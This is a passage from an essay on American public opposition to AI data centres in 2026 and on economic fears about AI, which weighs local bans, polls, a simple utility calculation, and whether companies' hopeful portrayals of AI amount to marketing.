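AI runs in data centres, and Americans have begun to stop companies from building them. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch belongs to an AI security company, 10a Labs, and sells detailed reports on the subject. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's count for the next three months as 45 projects worth $68 billion.

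Another firm, Relae, counted only cancellations. It found 16 projects, worth $64 billion, from July to September, compared with seven in the same months of 2025 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Of the 16, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew five. Relae's total leaves out delays, so it does not show that opposition weakened after the spring.

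*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there banned every data centre, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised, so the results exaggerate how united the country is against data centres. But opposition in Ohio went well beyond those towns. In an October Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

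These voters had reasons beyond any dislike of AI, which Americans as a whole viewed about as favourably as unfavourably that month. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns. Others objected to the cost to the public. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso said that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Explaining better what AI can do would not answer that complaint.

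It is less clear how much this opposition slows AI. A company refused permission in one county can often build in the next, so some of the cancelled investment has probably moved elsewhere. Wider restrictions are harder to avoid. More than 300 state bills on data centres appeared in the first six weeks of 2026, 14 states considered moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a statewide ban. New York has since launched the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments acting before any developer has proposed a project.

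If such rules spread, they would slow AI by limiting its computing power, but only crudely. A zoning board treats a data centre the same way whether it serves a hospital, a chatbot or a laboratory trying to build superintelligence. Brown and Duguid were right that society has ways to slow technology, but these rules are not aimed at the dangers that worry Amodei or Carlsmith.

### Expecting a share of the benefit

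People can believe that AI will make the country richer and still expect to be worse off themselves. In October 2026, the research firm CivicScience asked more than 7,300 American adults about AI's effects on economic growth and jobs. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that people who expected AI to speed up growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points. But people who doubted that AI would create more jobs outnumbered those who expected it to by 30.4 points. Growth was the only one of six measures with a positive balance.

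People who benefit from AI can still fear it. Anthropic surveyed 81,000 users of its model Claude, and *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that those whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing their jobs. Their worry can hardly come from ignorance of what AI can do, since they have seen how much faster their own work has become and can see that an employer may need fewer people to do it. The result may not hold for everyone, because the survey covered only people who had chosen to use Claude.

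The worry is also consistent with economic theory. Anthropic has published a tool for exploring how AI might change the economy, and NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) describes its most extreme scenario, in which output soars while nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs and fewer than half of them find new ones. At least 7% of workers would therefore stay unemployed. Suppose their incomes fall by 70%, and each worker values income logarithmically, as Drexler's governments value resources. A worker who does not know who will be unlucky would accept this future only if the pay of everyone else rose by a fraction *r* such that

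0.93 × ln(1 + *r*) > −0.07 × ln(0.3),

which means by about 9.5%. If most of the gain went to shareholders and pay rose by only 3%, the worker would be right to object, however fast the economy grew. If the government supported the unemployed so that their incomes fell by only 20%, a pay rise of 1.7% would be enough.

Drexler is hopeful about governments because he assumes that extra money matters less the more one has, but the same assumption gives workers reason to be cautious. If it holds, nobody should gamble what they have for a larger share, and an uninsured worker in a booming economy is being asked to take that gamble. Workers would also have to believe any promise of support, and a worker who accepts AI today cannot force a future government to pay. Rival powers face the same difficulty with promises to each other.

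Evidence from crops supports the same conclusion, since Filipino farmers grow GM maize for the extra income. Nobody has yet run a comparable test with AI, such as giving some towns a direct share of a data centre's revenue and seeing whether their residents vote differently.

### Hopeful pictures and marketing

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tried to describe a good outcome. He suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, curing most cancers and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also hoped for rapid growth in poor countries, though he was less confident that AI would reduce inequality than that it would produce inventions. In 2026 he explained that people need something inspiring to fight for, and that AI's enthusiasts and its safety advocates had both failed to provide it.

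Unlike a warning, a good picture of a technology's benefits can give people a reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive, and a standard for judging a company's behaviour. Drexler and his co-authors argued in 1991 that campaigners who mention only the dangers of a technology leave the subject to defence ministries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which draws on interviews in 159 countries, finds hope and alarm mostly within the same people, rather than in opposing camps. An Israeli lawyer, for example, saved time by using AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read alone. Such people may want to know how to get the benefit without the loss.

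Critics reply that companies describe the benefits to sell the product. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat utopian and apocalyptic predictions as two forms of the same hype, since both make the technology seem more powerful than it is. Amodei anticipated the charge in his 2024 essay, writing that he usually avoided talking about AI's benefits partly because a company that does so can sound like a propagandist. The month before the essay appeared, news outlets reported that Anthropic was seeking investment at a valuation of up to $40 billion.

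A financial motive does not make a prediction false, and Amodei has been at least as willing to describe the dangers as the benefits. One part of Bender and Hanna's criticism has also held up poorly, because AI can now do much that sceptics doubted it could. Their criticism is still a good reason to ask what hopeful predictions leave out. Tully and colleagues advise companies to aim their products at people who know little about AI and to emphasise how magical it seems. Support won this way depends on customers not coming to understand AI better.

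AI companies face two obstacles when they promote a hopeful view of AI. The first is that the public trusts them very little, and Kahan's nanotechnology experiment found that people with different values drew opposite conclusions from the same balanced text. Doctors or patients' groups might be more persuasive about cures than the head of a company that sells AI. The second is that curing diseases is already the hope Americans name most often. They hear much less about how they would pay for treatment if AI had taken their job.
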